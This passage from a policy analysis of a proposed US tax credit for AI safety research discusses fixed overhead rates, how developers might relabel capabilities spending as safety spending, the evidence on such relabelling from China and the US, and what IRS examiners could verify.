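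When one company runs both projects, requiring it to use the same method for both removes the excess. The company can claim $50m under the fixed rate or $70m on actual costs, so it chooses actual costs, which is the true amount. The Dutch research scheme works this way, with companies choosing once a year between actual costs and the flat hourly sum for all their projects. This doesn't help when the projects belong to different companies, since each will still pick whichever method gives it the larger claim.

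The Dutch sum also shows how much the result of a fixed rate depends on what the law multiplies it by. The 200 people on Projects A and B work 360,000 hours a year, almost all of which would be counted at the lower rate of €4. That would give about €1.5m for all costs other than wages, while the projects' computing power alone costs $160m.

### Canada's experience with research overhead

In Canada, a company can trace overhead costs, such as administration and utilities, to its research and claim the actual amount, or it can claim a fixed percentage of its researchers' pay instead. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Prescribed Proxy Amount Policy* (2022), the rate has been 55% since 2014. A company with C$1m of eligible research wages can therefore add C$550,000 to the costs that earn the credit without showing what it spent on overhead.

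The fixed rate used to be 65 percent. The Government of Canada (2012) announced in that year's budget that it would fall to 60 percent for 2013 and 55 percent afterward. When Members of Parliament asked for the evidence behind the cut, a Finance Department director said his department had done no specific study, although an expert panel had recommended one (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #87 for Finance in the 41st Parliament, 1st Session*). He said the rate might be "overly generous", given how many claimants used it, but he had no figures to share. About 25,000 taxpayers a year were claiming the research incentive.

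Companies use a fixed rate partly to avoid paperwork, so heavy use is limited evidence that the rate is generous. Suppose that tracking overhead would have cost a company C$40,000 a year. At the 20 percent credit rate then in force for larger companies, it would have needed C$200,000 of additional claims to cover that cost. With C$1m of wages and a fixed rate of 65 percent, the company would have claimed the fixed C$650,000 unless its actual overhead was above C$850,000. If its overhead stayed between those two amounts, it could have used the fixed rate every year even though its actual costs justified a larger credit.

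Cutting an optional rate also saves less than the size of the cut suggests, because companies can switch to claiming actual costs. If the same company had actual overhead of C$600,000 and could track it cheaply, it would have used the fixed rate at 65 percent and switched to actual costs at 55 percent. Its claim would have fallen by C$50,000, not C$100,000. Advisers quickly recognized this, and Newswire.ca's *Canadian businesses prepare for impact of federal budget on innovation* told companies that the traditional method, claiming actual costs, could now be more favorable in certain cases.

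Later statistics don't show what the cut did to research. A study in the Government of Canada's *Report on Federal Tax Expenditures* (2021) finds that the credit increases research spending, especially at small firms. But the study measured only wages and materials, because changes in what companies could claim would otherwise have looked like changes in research. For example, its figures show that total claimed spending fell from C$16.1bn in 2013 to C$14.6bn in 2014, when the lower overhead rate took full effect and equipment stopped qualifying. The number of claimants also fell, but it had been falling since 2009.

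Two details of the Canadian rule would suit a safety credit. The rate applies to wages excluding bonuses and profit-based pay, so a company can't claim more overhead because it had a good year. For an AI developer that pays half its compensation in bonuses and stock, this exclusion would halve the base. The rule also has an overall cap to keep the fixed amount from raising a company's claim above what its business spent.

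Wages would still be a poor base for an AI developer's shared infrastructure. The hypothetical developer spent $60m on safety staff, including Project B's annotators and testers, so a 55 percent rate would allow it $33m of overhead. Dividing the shared infrastructure cost in proportion to computing cost, and counting only Project B's extra $30m of computing, assigned $10m to safety. The rate should instead apply to the safety team's metered computing cost. This developer's shared infrastructure costs $200m, a third of the $600m its projects spend on computing. A 30 percent rate on the $30m of safety computing would give $9m, close to the $10m, and there would be no allocation key to dispute.

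### Other fixed rates

US federal grants use a fixed rate mainly to help organizations with little accounting capacity. A university normally negotiates a rate with the government for indirect costs, such as buildings and administration. A grant recipient without a negotiated rate can choose a flat rate of up to 15 percent of most direct costs, up from 10 percent before October 2024, and doesn't have to document its indirect costs. Equipment is excluded from the direct costs used in this calculation, so buying an expensive machine doesn't increase the amount paid for indirect costs.

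In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health tried to apply a 15 percent overhead rate to every university, including many that had negotiated rates above 50 percent. Universities sued, and a federal court blocked the change. A rate of 15 percent may be enough for a small charity, but a medical school with expensive laboratories could lose most of its overhead funding. AI developers differ in similar ways, since one may have staff read transcripts for its safety work while another uses large training runs.

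Canada does make one rate compulsory. When a company pays an unrelated contractor for research, only 80 percent of the payment earns the credit. The other 20 percent represents the contractor's profit, which the government didn't want to subsidize. In the Senate of Canada's *Proceedings of the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance* (2012), a finance official described this exclusion as a way to remove the profit using a proxy amount. Asking for the actual figure would have been impractical because the customer can't see its contractor's profit. But companies may change what they do to avoid the rate. The advisers at Newswire.ca suggested that some use more of their own staff instead of contractors.

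A fixed rate can also stand in for missing information. Ontario Creates' *What is the CRA’s 65% administrative position?* describes such a rate for an Ontario digital media tax credit, which covers the wages of people who develop a product. If a contractor's wage figures are unavailable, the tax agency accepts 65 percent of the labor part of the invoice as wages. This works because another company holds the payroll. An AI developer holds its own records and could make the actual figure unavailable by not keeping them, so a fallback rate for safety work would have to be low enough that the developer gained nothing by doing so.

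The simplest fixed rate is zero, which excludes the cost entirely. Canada dropped equipment, including leased equipment, from its research incentive in 2014. An official told the Senate committee that equipment was probably the most complex element of the claims and made up only about 5 percent of the spending in one year. Equipment acquired or leased after December 15, 2024 can count again, according to the Government of Canada's *Calculate allowable expenditures*. A safety credit could avoid most of the difficulties with training runs by excluding computing power in the same way. But computing power is three-quarters of the hypothetical developer's project spending, and a credit that excluded it would do nothing for safety methods that need large experiments.

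### Setting and revising the rate

None of these governments published a convincing basis for its percentage. The 2015 software proposal states the 25 and 10 percent figures without deriving them, Canada changed its rate without a study, and the Texas committee approved 65 percent for steam generators by a single vote. The rate for a safety credit could have a better basis if a technical agency first took a random sample of mixed projects from all the large developers and had independent engineers estimate the incremental cost of safety in each. The agency would weight the results by cost, so that a $200m training run counted for more than a $2m experiment.

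The sample used to set the fixed rate has to include projects whose developers wouldn't choose that rate. Suppose five $100m projects have true safety shares of 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 percent. The average is 25 percent, so the agency makes that the optional rate. The two developers with the highest shares claim their actual costs, and the other three use the rate. If the agency later examines only those three, it finds an average of 15 percent and cuts the rate to 15 percent. The project at 25 percent then switches to actual costs, which leaves two projects with an average of 10 percent. If the agency cuts the rate again, to 10 percent, only the project at 5 percent still uses it.

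As the fixed rate falls, the total claim gets closer to the true $125m, from $155m at 25 percent to $135m at 15 percent and $130m at 10 percent. But fewer developers use the simple method at each lower rate. An optional rate should therefore be well below the average share, and its purpose should be to spare small claimants the cost of proof.

For large mixed projects, a fixed addition to recorded safety costs would work better than a fixed share of the whole project. In the original version of Project B, the developer could document $20m of annotations and tests, and the training run needed another $10m of computing power to use them. An addition of 50 percent would bring the claim to $30m, the full safety cost, though that match is a coincidence of these figures. Spending more on capabilities wouldn't increase the claim, because the rate would apply only to recorded safety costs. However,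 a project whose entire safety cost was a longer training run would get nothing. The addition would also magnify errors, since each dollar that the developer wrongly recorded as safety would add $1.50 to the claim. Even so, it would give a better incentive than paying a quarter of the cost of every mixed run.

The rate would need frequent revision because training methods change quickly. Tax rules are usually slow to change. After Congress excluded internal software in 1986, the Treasury didn't propose regulations until 1997. It issued final ones in January 2001, reopened them the same month, proposed another version that December, and settled the question only in 2016. The safety credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would expire after only ten years. Congress should therefore set the first rate to expire, perhaps after three years, and require the agency to publish each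 new rate before the tax year in which it applies. Each training run should keep the rate in force when it began, so that developers know the rate when they decide what to train.

If the rate for mixed work fell from 25 to 20 percent, the developer with the separate filter could claim only $64m for Project B instead of $72.5m, with no change in the work. The law would have to require a recalculation of the previous year's figure, as with a change of allocation key, or the drop could eliminate the developer's whole credit.

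## How could a developer inflate its safety share?

Relabelling means reporting existing spending in a subsidized category without changing the work, for example by moving some of Project B's costs from capabilities to safety on the tax return. The developer did spend the money and has the payroll records and invoices to prove it, so an examiner can dispute only what the money was for.

### What a relabelled dollar is worth

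Each dollar relabelled as safety spending earns the developer 25 cents if it can claim the safety credit on top of the ordinary research credit. The gain is the same if the dollar could never have earned the ordinary credit, such as a dollar spent buying a processor.

If the safety credit replaces the ordinary one, relabelling a dollar of research gains 11 cents for a company that gives up the 14 percent version of the ordinary credit and 5 cents for one that gives up the full 20 percent. The 11-cent gain depends on the dollar still counting toward the three-year average that reduces later ordinary credits, as the Tax Court required for orphan drug testing. If the dollar didn't count, the gain would be about 18 cents, because the ordinary credit on a dollar of research is worth only about 7 cents after the reduction in later credits.

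The developer also has to consider what happens if the IRS disallows the claim. It then loses the credit and may pay a penalty. Ignoring interest and reputation:

expected gain = credit × (1 − chance of disallowance) − penalty rate × credit × chance of disallowance

The gain is zero when:

chance of disallowance = 1 ÷ (1 + penalty rate)

With a 20 percent penalty, relabelling pays unless the IRS would disallow more than about 83 percent (1 ÷ 1.2) of the relabelled dollars. The size of the credit doesn't affect this break-even point, because the gain and the loss are both proportional to the credit.

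To disallow the credit on a relabelled dollar, the IRS has to examine the return, notice the cost and win the dispute over it. If the chances of these are 90, 50 and 60 percent, the combined chance is 27 percent, and the developer can expect to keep about 17 of the 25 cents after the expected penalty. The penalty would have to be 270 percent of the disallowed credit to remove the expected gain.

The 20 percent penalty is the usual one for an inaccurate US return, but it isn't automatic. It applies to tax underpaid through negligence or a "substantial understatement". For a large, profitable corporation, an understatement is generally substantial if it exceeds $10m, which at a 25 percent credit rate means relabelling more than $40m. A company can avoid the penalty if it had substantial legal authority for its position, or if it had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. In the research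 credit cases described earlier, the shipbuilder and the engineering firm owed penalties, but the poultry producer didn't. If the penalty applies to only half of disallowed claims, the break-even chance rises to 91 percent. If it never applies, relabelling pays as long as the developer has some chance of success.

The civil penalty for fraud is 75 percent, which lowers the break-even chance to 57 percent. The IRS has to prove the fraud with clear and convincing evidence, and the people responsible may also face criminal charges.

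Congress could change these odds by making a company's choice between the two credits final, so that a developer that loses its safety claim can't go back and take the ordinary 14 percent. An honest claim would then earn a certain 14 cents per dollar, while a relabelled dollar would earn 25 cents if the claim succeeds and cost 5 cents in penalty if it fails. Relabelling would break even at about a 37 percent chance of failure. However, the rule would also punish a developer that honestly misjudged a difficult project, so it would suit only costs that the law defines clearly.

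### Last year's figure

A credit that depends on the previous year's spending gives the developer a reason to gradually relabel capabilities spending as safety spending. Haykel says this condition in the Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal ensures that the credit encourages new investment rather than subsidizing existing work. That is true only if the developer measures safety spending the same way every year.

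Suppose the developer's true safety spending is $90m a year for ten years, with $60m in Project A and the extra $30m in Project B. The developer could relabel Project B's other $170m a year as safety spending. The table shows the total credit over the ten years under each reading of the condition, if the IRS accepts every claim. We leave out shared infrastructure.

| What the developer reports | Credit on all spending if it exceeds last year's | Credit on the increase only |
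|---|---|---|
| The true $90m every year | $0 | $0 |
| $1m more each year, reaching $100m | $239m | $2.5m |
| $17m more each year, reaching $260m | $459m | $42.5m |
| $260m from the first year on | $65m | $42.5m |
| $260m and $90m in alternate years | $325m | $212.5m |

On the first reading, the developer needs to relabel only $1m in the first year to collect $22.75m. Relabelling everything at once earns much less over the decade than relabelling slowly, because the developer uses up its room for growth in one year. A slow rise would also look more natural to an examiner. But if a company's research budget doubles every year, its honest safety spending would probably meet the condition without any relabelling.

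A credit on the increase alone removes the reward for going slowly, but the developer can still claim the same increase five times by repeatedly moving the $170m into safety one year and out the next. Congress could prevent this by comparing each year with the highest of several earlier years.

The developer also gains from reporting a low starting figure. If the credit covers only the increase in spending, reporting $50m instead of the true $90m for the year before the credit begins adds $10m to the first credit, or 25 cents for each omitted dollar. Omitting a dollar from one earlier year raises the 14 percent version of the ordinary credit by only about 2.3 cents, because that formula subtracts half of a three-year average.

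A developer could have a low starting figure without falsifying any records. Developers have little reason to search mixed projects for safety costs before the credit exists, and a strong reason afterward. A developer that expects the law to pass could also postpone real safety work until the first eligible year, which would be worse than relabelling because it would delay the research itself. Using a starting year that ended before Congress began debating the credit would prevent the delay, but the records for that year would probably be poor.

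### What Chinese firms did at a threshold

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on relabelling. It studies InnoCom, a program that taxes qualifying high-tech companies at 15 percent. The standard rate was 33 percent until a 2008 reform and 25 percent afterward. To qualify, a company has to spend a minimum share of its sales on research. After the reform, that minimum was 6 percent for small firms, 4 percent for medium ones and 3 percent for large ones.

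Crossing the threshold cuts the tax on all of a company's profit, so the last bit of research spending can save far more in tax than it costs. A large firm with sales of 300m yuan, profit of 30m yuan and research spending of 7.5m yuan (2.5 percent of sales) would need to spend another 1.5m yuan to qualify, which would save it 3m yuan in tax. The prior-year condition in the US proposal would create the same kind of cliff.

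Chen and colleagues used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms clustered just above the threshold for their own size but not at the other two. Large foreign-owned firms had low tax rates before the reform and began to cluster at 3 percent only after losing them. Chen and colleagues estimate that in 2011 the program raised reported research by about 25 percent among large firms near the threshold, 17 percent among medium ones and 10 percent among small ones.

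To find out how much of this was relabelling, the economists looked at firms' other administrative expenses. Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, alongside office equipment, business travel and administrators' pay. If a firm relabels some of these costs as research, its other administrative expenses should fall by the same amount. They fell sharply at each threshold. Among large firms, the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify.

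The study fits a model to these patterns and estimates that relabelling made up 24.2 percent of the research the firms reported. The share was about 4 percent for a firm at the tenth percentile and 42 percent for one at the ninetieth. Firms with poorer opportunities for research relabelled more. But the firms that responded to the program also did more real research, about 16 percent more at the median.

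The study also looked for other kinds of manipulation and found none. Sales didn't jump or fall at the thresholds, and firms didn't appear to manipulate costs outside administration. Chinese tax officials hold invoices from both sides of a sale, which makes sales hard to fake. Firms relabelled costs where one accounting heading contained both kinds and no outside record separated them. Safety and capabilities work share a heading in the same way, and the same engineers often do both.

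The drop in administrative costs doesn't prove that firms relabeled spending as research. Some may have found research they had previously failed to count, or actually moved money from administration to research. When the economists assumed that a quarter of the drop was a real cut in administrative spending, most of their other estimates hardly changed. The 24 percent figure still shouldn't be used directly to forecast what AI developers would do, because it comes from manufacturers facing a much larger reward under a different tax authority.

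### How relabelling changes the price of research

Chen and colleagues used the same model to estimate how relabelling affects a subsidy's value for money. They simulated a credit like the older US one, which paid 20 percent of research spending above a base amount, and measured the tax revenue lost per unit of real research gained, so a lower score is better. Without relabelling, the credit scored 0.15, compared with 2.5 for the Chinese program. When firms relabelled as much as they did in China, the credit scored 4.13. The two policies scored the same when relabelling made up about 14 percent of reported research.

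Relabelling has such a large effect because a credit on growth covers only the increase in spending, which is small compared with the total. Suppose the credit persuades our developer to raise its true safety spending from $90m to $100m. If the developer reports accurately, the government pays $2.5m for $10m of new research. If relabelled costs make up 24 percent of what it reports, it reports about $132m, and the government pays $10.4m for the same $10m of research.

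In another simulation, with the threshold at 6 percent, lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points. The break-even formula doesn't capture this effect because it assumes relabelling takes no effort. In practice, staff have to rewrite records and prepare explanations, and a larger credit makes more of that effort worthwhile. This weakens the earlier argument for paying a high rate on a narrow base. At a 67 percent rate, incremental cost is still the right base in principle, but the developer gains 67 cents for each dollar it falsely adds to that base.

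The Chinese program did better than the credit in the simulation partly because officials could concentrate on fewer firms. Applicants had to pass a special audit, while inspectors for an ordinary credit have to cover every company that claims it. A safety credit would have few large claimants, so the IRS could concentrate on them without copying the Chinese program's threshold.

### Evidence from US companies

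US evidence is less direct. *Limits of tax regulation* (2019), by Laplante and co-authors, examined companies that use ambiguity in the tax rules to classify indirect costs as research. Companies that did this one standard deviation more, a sizable difference, had effective tax rates (tax as a share of profit) that were 1.7 percent lower in their accounts and 1.5 percent lower when measured by cash taxes.

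Companies that used the practice also tended to hold larger reserves for tax benefits they might not be able to keep, which suggests that at least some of them knew their claims were vulnerable. But accounting rules require a reserve whenever a tax position is uncertain enough, so holding one isn't an admission of dishonesty. The study also infers the practice from statistical patterns, so some of the classification it counts as strategic may be accurate.

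Studying the US credit, the economist Nirupama Rao estimated that a 10 percent fall in the cost of research led the average firm to raise its research spending, relative to sales, by 19.8 percent in the short run. In a smaller sample, companies responded largely by increasing spending that qualified for the credit. That could mean they changed the type of research they did or how they described it.

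For an ordinary research subsidy, a rise in qualifying spending with little change in the total is a warning sign of relabelling. A safety credit is supposed to produce that pattern by moving money from capabilities to safety. If our developer reported $50m more for safety and $50m less for capabilities, its accounts would look the same whether it had moved 100 engineers to new work or only changed their job descriptions. Economists could therefore find relabelling harder to measure under a safety credit than under the Chinese program.

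Companies can also shift costs openly when a rule allows it. *Tax Avoidance as an R&D Subsidy* uses IRS data to study agreements under which US multinationals share research costs with their foreign affiliates. In 2005 the Tax Court unexpectedly ruled that companies could leave employee stock options out of the shared costs. The US parent could then take the full cost of the options, which increased its US deductions. Because the ruling made this legal, better fraud detection would not have recovered any of the lost tax.

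### Moving the overhead instead

A developer can also raise its claim by changing the measure used to divide its shared costs. *Overhead Allocation and Incentives for Cost Minimization in Defense Procurement* (Rogerson, 1992) analyzes this incentive for companies that sell to both the US military and private customers. In its model, a commercial product sells at the market price regardless of what the company's accounts show, but the price of a military product with no competitor depends heavily on its reported cost. The company therefore wants to charge more of its overhead to the military product, and it can do so if it allocates overhead in proportion to direct labor, meaning the pay of people who work on each product.

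His example starts with $100 of labor on each of two products and $300 of overhead. Each product gets half the overhead, so its reported cost is $250. The company then spends another $100 on unnecessary labor for the military product. That product now has two-thirds of the labor, so it gets $200 of overhead and its reported cost rises to $400. The government pays $150 more, so the company gains $50 after covering the extra labor.

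In general, the profit from one more dollar of labor on a product is:

overhead per dollar of labor × (share reimbursed on this product − average share reimbursed) − share not reimbursed on this product

Rogerson used the accounts of four large aerospace companies to estimate that a company would bring in between $1.20 and $1.44 for each dollar of labor it wasted on a well-funded contract without competition. Wasting materials would bring no profit, because the companies didn't allocate overhead to materials. He expected companies to avoid outright waste if they could use the extra labor productively, such as by making parts themselves instead of buying them, or by automating less. An audit would probably miss this, since the company did spend the money and auditors are better at confirming an expense than at judging whether it was necessary.

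Now apply the formula to our developer, with shared infrastructure divided by staff cost. There is $200m of infrastructure for $200m of project staff, so each dollar of staff attracts a dollar of infrastructure. The credit reimburses 25 percent of safety costs and nothing on capabilities. If safety has 30 percent of the staff cost, the average reimbursement is 7.5 percent. One wasted dollar of safety staff changes profit by:

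1 × (0.25 − 0.075) − 0.75 = −0.575

The developer loses about 57 cents, so a 25 percent credit wouldn't make pure waste profitable as the defense contracts did. But it could distort the choice between people and computing power. A dollar spent on safety staff earns about 42 cents of credit once the extra infrastructure is included, while a dollar spent on safety compute earns 25. The developer could pay people up to about $1.30m for work that $1m of computing power would do equally well, such as reading transcripts for signs of deception, and be no worse off.

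A developer would be most tempted to assign existing staff to the team where their salaries earn the most credit. Suppose 20 engineers, who cost $10m a year, test every new model for both dangerous behavior and coding skill. If they belong to a capabilities team, the developer gets no credit for them. If they are assigned to the safety team and the IRS accepts all their pay as safety spending, the developer gets $2.5m for their pay and another $2.5m because $10m of infrastructure then counts as safety spending too. An examiner could check where the engineers sit, whom they report to and how many hours they work without finding anything false.

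Splitting the infrastructure cost in proportion to computing cost would remove the second $2.5m. But it would give the developer a reason to run mixed jobs from a safety account, since each $1m of computing power moved there would earn $333,000 instead of $250,000. That extra reward is smaller, and job logs are harder to rearrange than an organization chart.

### Did defense contractors do it?

Later studies give less support to the idea that contractors profited much from shifting overhead. *An examination of the economic consequences associated with government contractors' choice* (McGowan and Vendrzyk, 1999) found that companies were more likely to allocate overhead by total cost, even where a single item such as labor might have suited their cost structure. A company that does this can't shift more overhead to a contract by replacing a dollar of materials with a dollar of labor.

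In 2002 the same authors tested the theory more directly in *The Relation between Cost Shifting and Segment Profitability in the Defense-Contracting Industry*. They confirmed that contractors earned unusually high profits on government work from 1984 to 1989, when there was little competition for contracts, but found no evidence that cost shifting explained those profits. This was true even among the 100 largest contractors, which probably had the most bargaining power.

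This is good evidence that companies didn't earn Rogerson's $1.44. His figure measures an incentive, and managers may have ignored it or had better ways to make money. The later test doesn't rule out smaller shifts that had little effect on overall profit.

Hospitals seem to have responded more clearly to a similar incentive. In 1983 Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people, began paying fixed amounts for inpatients while continuing to reimburse the cost of treating outpatients. Hospitals then allocated more of their costs to outpatients, and their Medicare outpatient revenue rose quickly. Some of this reflected a real change in where patients received care rather than cost shifting.

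The defense studies suggest that a safety credit won't necessarily be heavily abused just because abuse is possible in theory. The Chinese study is closer to the problem of relabelling a mixed project, because firms there also had to classify their spending to get a tax benefit.

### Would a developer bother?

Arbel doubts that developers would game the credit to fund capabilities work. They already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so he thinks an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy into that research would be "economically irrational". He adds that they would risk their reputations. He accepts that companies can game tax credits in principle, and suggests combining the credits with public awards for safety research, which he considers harder to fake.

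The first reason counts against the scheme he describes, in which a company uses the subsidy to expand its capabilities research. If capabilities work already gets all the money it can use, a few million more will change little. But a company can relabel its work without changing its research or devising an elaborate scheme. Our developer could gain $42.5m by claiming all of Project B instead of its $30m incremental cost. Even if lawyers and accountants charged $2m to prepare the claim, the expected gain would be large unless the IRS was very likely to reject it.

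Arbel's point limits the harm. If the extra credit doesn't lead to more capabilities research, relabelling mainly transfers money from taxpayers to shareholders. That is still a failure for a credit meant to increase safety research.

Reputation could matter more. Suppose the developer relabels $50m, for a credit of $12.5m, and has the 27 percent chance of disallowance used earlier. It can expect to gain about $8.5m after penalties. Relabelling would be unprofitable only if each disallowed claim also cost the developer at least $31m through damage to its reputation. A safety-minded developer might lose that much if a scandal drove away a few leading researchers or a large customer.

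But tax returns are confidential, and most disputes end without a public trial. Even a public dispute may do little damage if it is about how to allocate the costs of a training run. The risk of bad publicity didn't stop Meta from claiming for its data centers, although Meta stood to save far more than a modest safety subsidy would offer. Concern for its reputation is more likely to deter a developer from inventing safety work than from claiming a generous share of the costs of work it really did.

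### Fraud, aggressive claims and honest disagreement

Fraud requires a knowingly false claim. It is fraud if a manager changes a finished job's tag from capabilities to safety, knowing that the job had no safety purpose, and the company claims the cost. Claiming annotators' pay for harm comparisons they never made is also fraud.

An aggressive claim uses real facts but resolves every doubt in the developer's favor. For example, a developer might believe that safety added $30m to Project B but claim the $80m stand-alone cost, because the law refers only to "costs attributable to safety". This raises the credit from $7.5m to $20m without a false timesheet or invoice. It can also be legal to draw a component's boundaries so that it just meets the 80 percent threshold, to choose a favorable allocation key, or to use an optional percentage only when it exceeds the true share.

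Two engineers may also honestly disagree about Project B's incremental safety cost. If one estimates $25m and the other $35m, the credit differs by $2.5m. But honest errors should sometimes lower the claim. If a developer makes ten separate close calls and all ten raise its credit, the pattern deserves attention, since ten fair coin tosses would all come up heads only once in 1,024 tries on average. The pattern wouldn't prove dishonesty, because one mistaken assumption can affect all ten decisions.

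A fraudulent claim carries a 75 percent penalty and a risk of prosecution, but a developer that makes an aggressive claim with respectable legal support may only have to repay the disallowed credit with interest. Fraud would be particularly hard for the IRS to prove for joint costs, because such costs have no true split. Clearer wording in the law would help. If the law defined the safety cost as the extra cost over an equally capable model, an internal estimate of $30m would be strong evidence against a claim for $80m. If the law required only a reasonable allocation, the same estimate might show only that the developer had considered another method.

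## What can a tax authority check, and at what cost?

An IRS examiner can check most of a developer's reported spending, but much less of what the developer says the spending was for. Suppose the hypothetical developer makes the aggressive claim from the previous section, which uses stand-alone cost to count 40 percent of Project B as safety. It also claims all of Project A, divides the shared infrastructure by compute cost, and counts the same 40 percent of Project B's computing power as safety. The IRS thinks only incremental cost should count.

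| | Developer's claim | On incremental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | $60m | $60m |
| Project B | $80m | $30m |
| Shared infrastructure | $25.3m | $10m |
| Total | $165.3m | $100m |
| Credit | $41.3m | $25m |

The two sides could agree about every invoice and still be $16.3m apart.

### What the examiner sees on the return

Companies claim the ordinary research credit on Form 6765. Section G, a new part of the form, breaks the claim down by business component. The IRS first planned to require Section G for 2025 but postponed it (IRS, 2025), so most claimants must complete it for tax years beginning after 2025. There is no sign of another delay. In late November, *Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study* (Hehle, 2026) still described the section as mandatory for 2026 returns.

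The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) list what a claimant reports for each component. The claimant gives a name or code that matches its own books, says whether the component is a product, a process or something else, and identifies the type of any software. It enters wages in three columns, for doing the research, directly supervising it and directly supporting it, and enters supplies, computer rental and contract research in one column each.

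The claimant lists its components from the most expensive down until they cover at least 80 percent of its qualified research expenses, but it never has to list more than 50. It combines the rest on one line. Small businesses that take the credit against payroll tax are exempt. So are companies with no more than $1.5m of research expenses and $50m of gross receipts, if they claim on an original return. The final instructions clarified in February that the $50m is an average over the previous three years (KPMG, 2026).

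This coverage rule is awkward for a safety credit because it can leave pure safety work without its own line. Suppose each of the developer's three projects is a component and all $800m of their cost qualifies. Project C is 67.5 percent of the total and Project B is 25 percent, so the two together pass 80 percent. Project A, the only one devoted wholly to safety, would be included in the combined line. If the developer treated the whole model as one component, the examiner would see a single line for all three projects.

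The return also would not explain what any project was for. The IRS had proposed that claimants describe the information they were trying to discover, but dropped this for original returns after companies commented on the draft (IRS 2024). The proposed form would have required more than 600 new data points, according to the law firm Winthrop. The IRS has also stopped requiring refund claims to name the people who did each research activity or state what each person was trying to find out, as an internal IRS memo confirms.

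### What a safety column would add

The cheapest reform would be to add a column to Section G for the amount of each component's cost that the developer claims as safety. The developer would have to commit to a figure when it files. The IRS could then compare that figure with those from earlier years and other developers, and check whether the developer had claimed the same dollar under both credits. For this to work, the developer would have to list every component with a safety claim above some modest amount, however small the component's share of total research.

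The examiner would still learn little about Project B from a single column, because the developer could enter $80m as easily as $30m. Two columns would be better. The developer would enter costs that exist only because of the safety aim in the first column, and safety's share of all other costs in the second. For Project B, it would enter $20m for the harm annotations and safety tests in the first and $60m in the second. The examiner would then know, before asking any questions, that three-quarters of the claim rests on an estimate.

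Claimants must already state on the form whether they have included any new categories of expense. If they have moved costs into a category they didn't use before, they must adjust the earlier years used in the calculation. A safety credit could likewise require developers to report any change in what they count as safety. Giving a false answer would be riskier than quietly changing a definition in an internal spreadsheet.

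### From the return to the training logs

Choosing which claims to examine would be easy, since there would probably be only a few large ones. Roberson, Donatello and colleagues (2026), in *Research Credit Audits*, expect the IRS to use pattern-detection software on Form 6765 to flag credits that jump without a matching change in revenue or staff, and first-time claims by mature businesses. The second flag would be useless in the first year of a safety credit, when every claim would be a first-time claim. A jump in safety spending with no change in safety staff would still be a reason to question a claim.

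The examiner then sends the developer written requests for documents. For this claim, they should cover the ledger for each project, payroll, cloud invoices, scheduler logs, the worksheet behind the 40 percent, and the proposal that managers read when they approved Project B. If the return calls the project "safety post-training" but the proposal promised better coding and fewer needless refusals, the developer will have to explain the difference. Mondaq's *6 Critical Actions To Take Before An R&D Credit Audit* warns companies that IRS examiners routinely challenge components that are vague or combine several products.

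Documents written at the time of the work deserve more weight than well-written explanations. Roberson and colleagues, tax practitioners at KPMG, say examiners have become skeptical of generic AI-written summaries, especially when the same wording appears in several projects or the text seems to have been written long after the work. An AI developer could produce a fluent safety rationale for each of 10,000 training jobs in an afternoon, but would find it harder to produce emails from the weeks when engineers proposed those jobs.

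The work gets harder as the examiner moves from amounts to purposes:

| What the examiner checks | Main evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Projects A and B cost $260m | Payroll, invoices, bank records | A revenue agent, who conducts ordinary audits |
| Each processor hour has the right price | Rental contracts, total hours used | A revenue agent |
| Jobs tagged as safety used the hours claimed | Scheduler logs, a sample of jobs | A revenue agent with a data specialist |
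| The annotations and tests concerned harm | A sample of comparisons and test code | An engineer |
| Project B would have cost $170m without the safety aim | Proposals, similar projects, small experiments | An engineer who has trained large models |

An examiner could use the first four checks to settle Project A and the $20m of separate safety work in Project B. Most of the $16.3m dispute depends on the last check. That includes the infrastructure, because the examiner can recompute its share once there is a figure for Project B.

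Small experiments might narrow the range. The developer could train two models at a thousandth of Project B's size, one with the harm data and one without, until both reached the same score on capabilities tests. The two runs would cost about $280,000 in computing power. If the model without harm data needed 7 percent less computing power, that would support an incremental compute cost of about $10m for the full project. But harm data might cost proportionately more or less at full scale, and the developer would probably have to run the experiment itself, on tests it had helped choose.

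### A pending case about incremental cost

The IRS already argues in some research credit cases that only incremental costs should count. J.G. Boswell, a group of agricultural companies, claimed the credit for trials meant to improve its crops. According to Roberson and colleagues, the IRS says that most of the trials were about how to grow crops, and that for research on a production process, only costs above those of normal production should count. The IRS relies on an earlier decision against the chemical company Union Carbide. Boswell replies that the statute covers all the costs of doing research, including supplies it would have used anyway.

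This resembles the dispute over Project B, because the developer would have bought most of the computing power without any safety aim. In 2022 the Tax Court declined to rule that ordinary production costs are always excluded, and said it needed a trial. The trial took place in November 2025, and the parties were still filing briefs in April 2026. Two industry associations have supported Boswell, arguing that the statute makes no exception for ordinary costs. If that view prevails, a safety credit that borrowed the wording of section 41 would give examiners a weak basis for limiting the credit to incremental cost.

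### Does the IRS have the people?

Disputes over this kind of claim were common long before the recent staff cuts. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the IRS and companies often disagreed about which expenses qualified for the research credit and what records a company needed to prove them. It also found that a few hundred of the largest corporations received most of the credit. A safety credit would probably be even more concentrated, which would make claims easier to check because examiners could learn one small industry.

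The IRS now has fewer people to check claims. In 2025 it lost about 27 percent of its workforce, including about 26 percent of its revenue agents and 28 percent of its appeals staff, according to official figures cited by Roberson and colleagues. They also cite a ProPublica report that the IRS eliminated 120 of roughly 260 engineering jobs in the division that examines large businesses. They now see more audits led by relatively junior engineers, who often have little experience of the company's industry. The IRS used to refer claims involving internal-use software to MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, but stopped after canceling its contracts.

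Roberson and colleagues haven't seen a meaningful fall in the number of audits, and they say the research credit remains a priority. Their evidence comes from advising companies that the IRS examines, so it is more informative about large claimants, the ones that matter for a safety credit, than about the rest.

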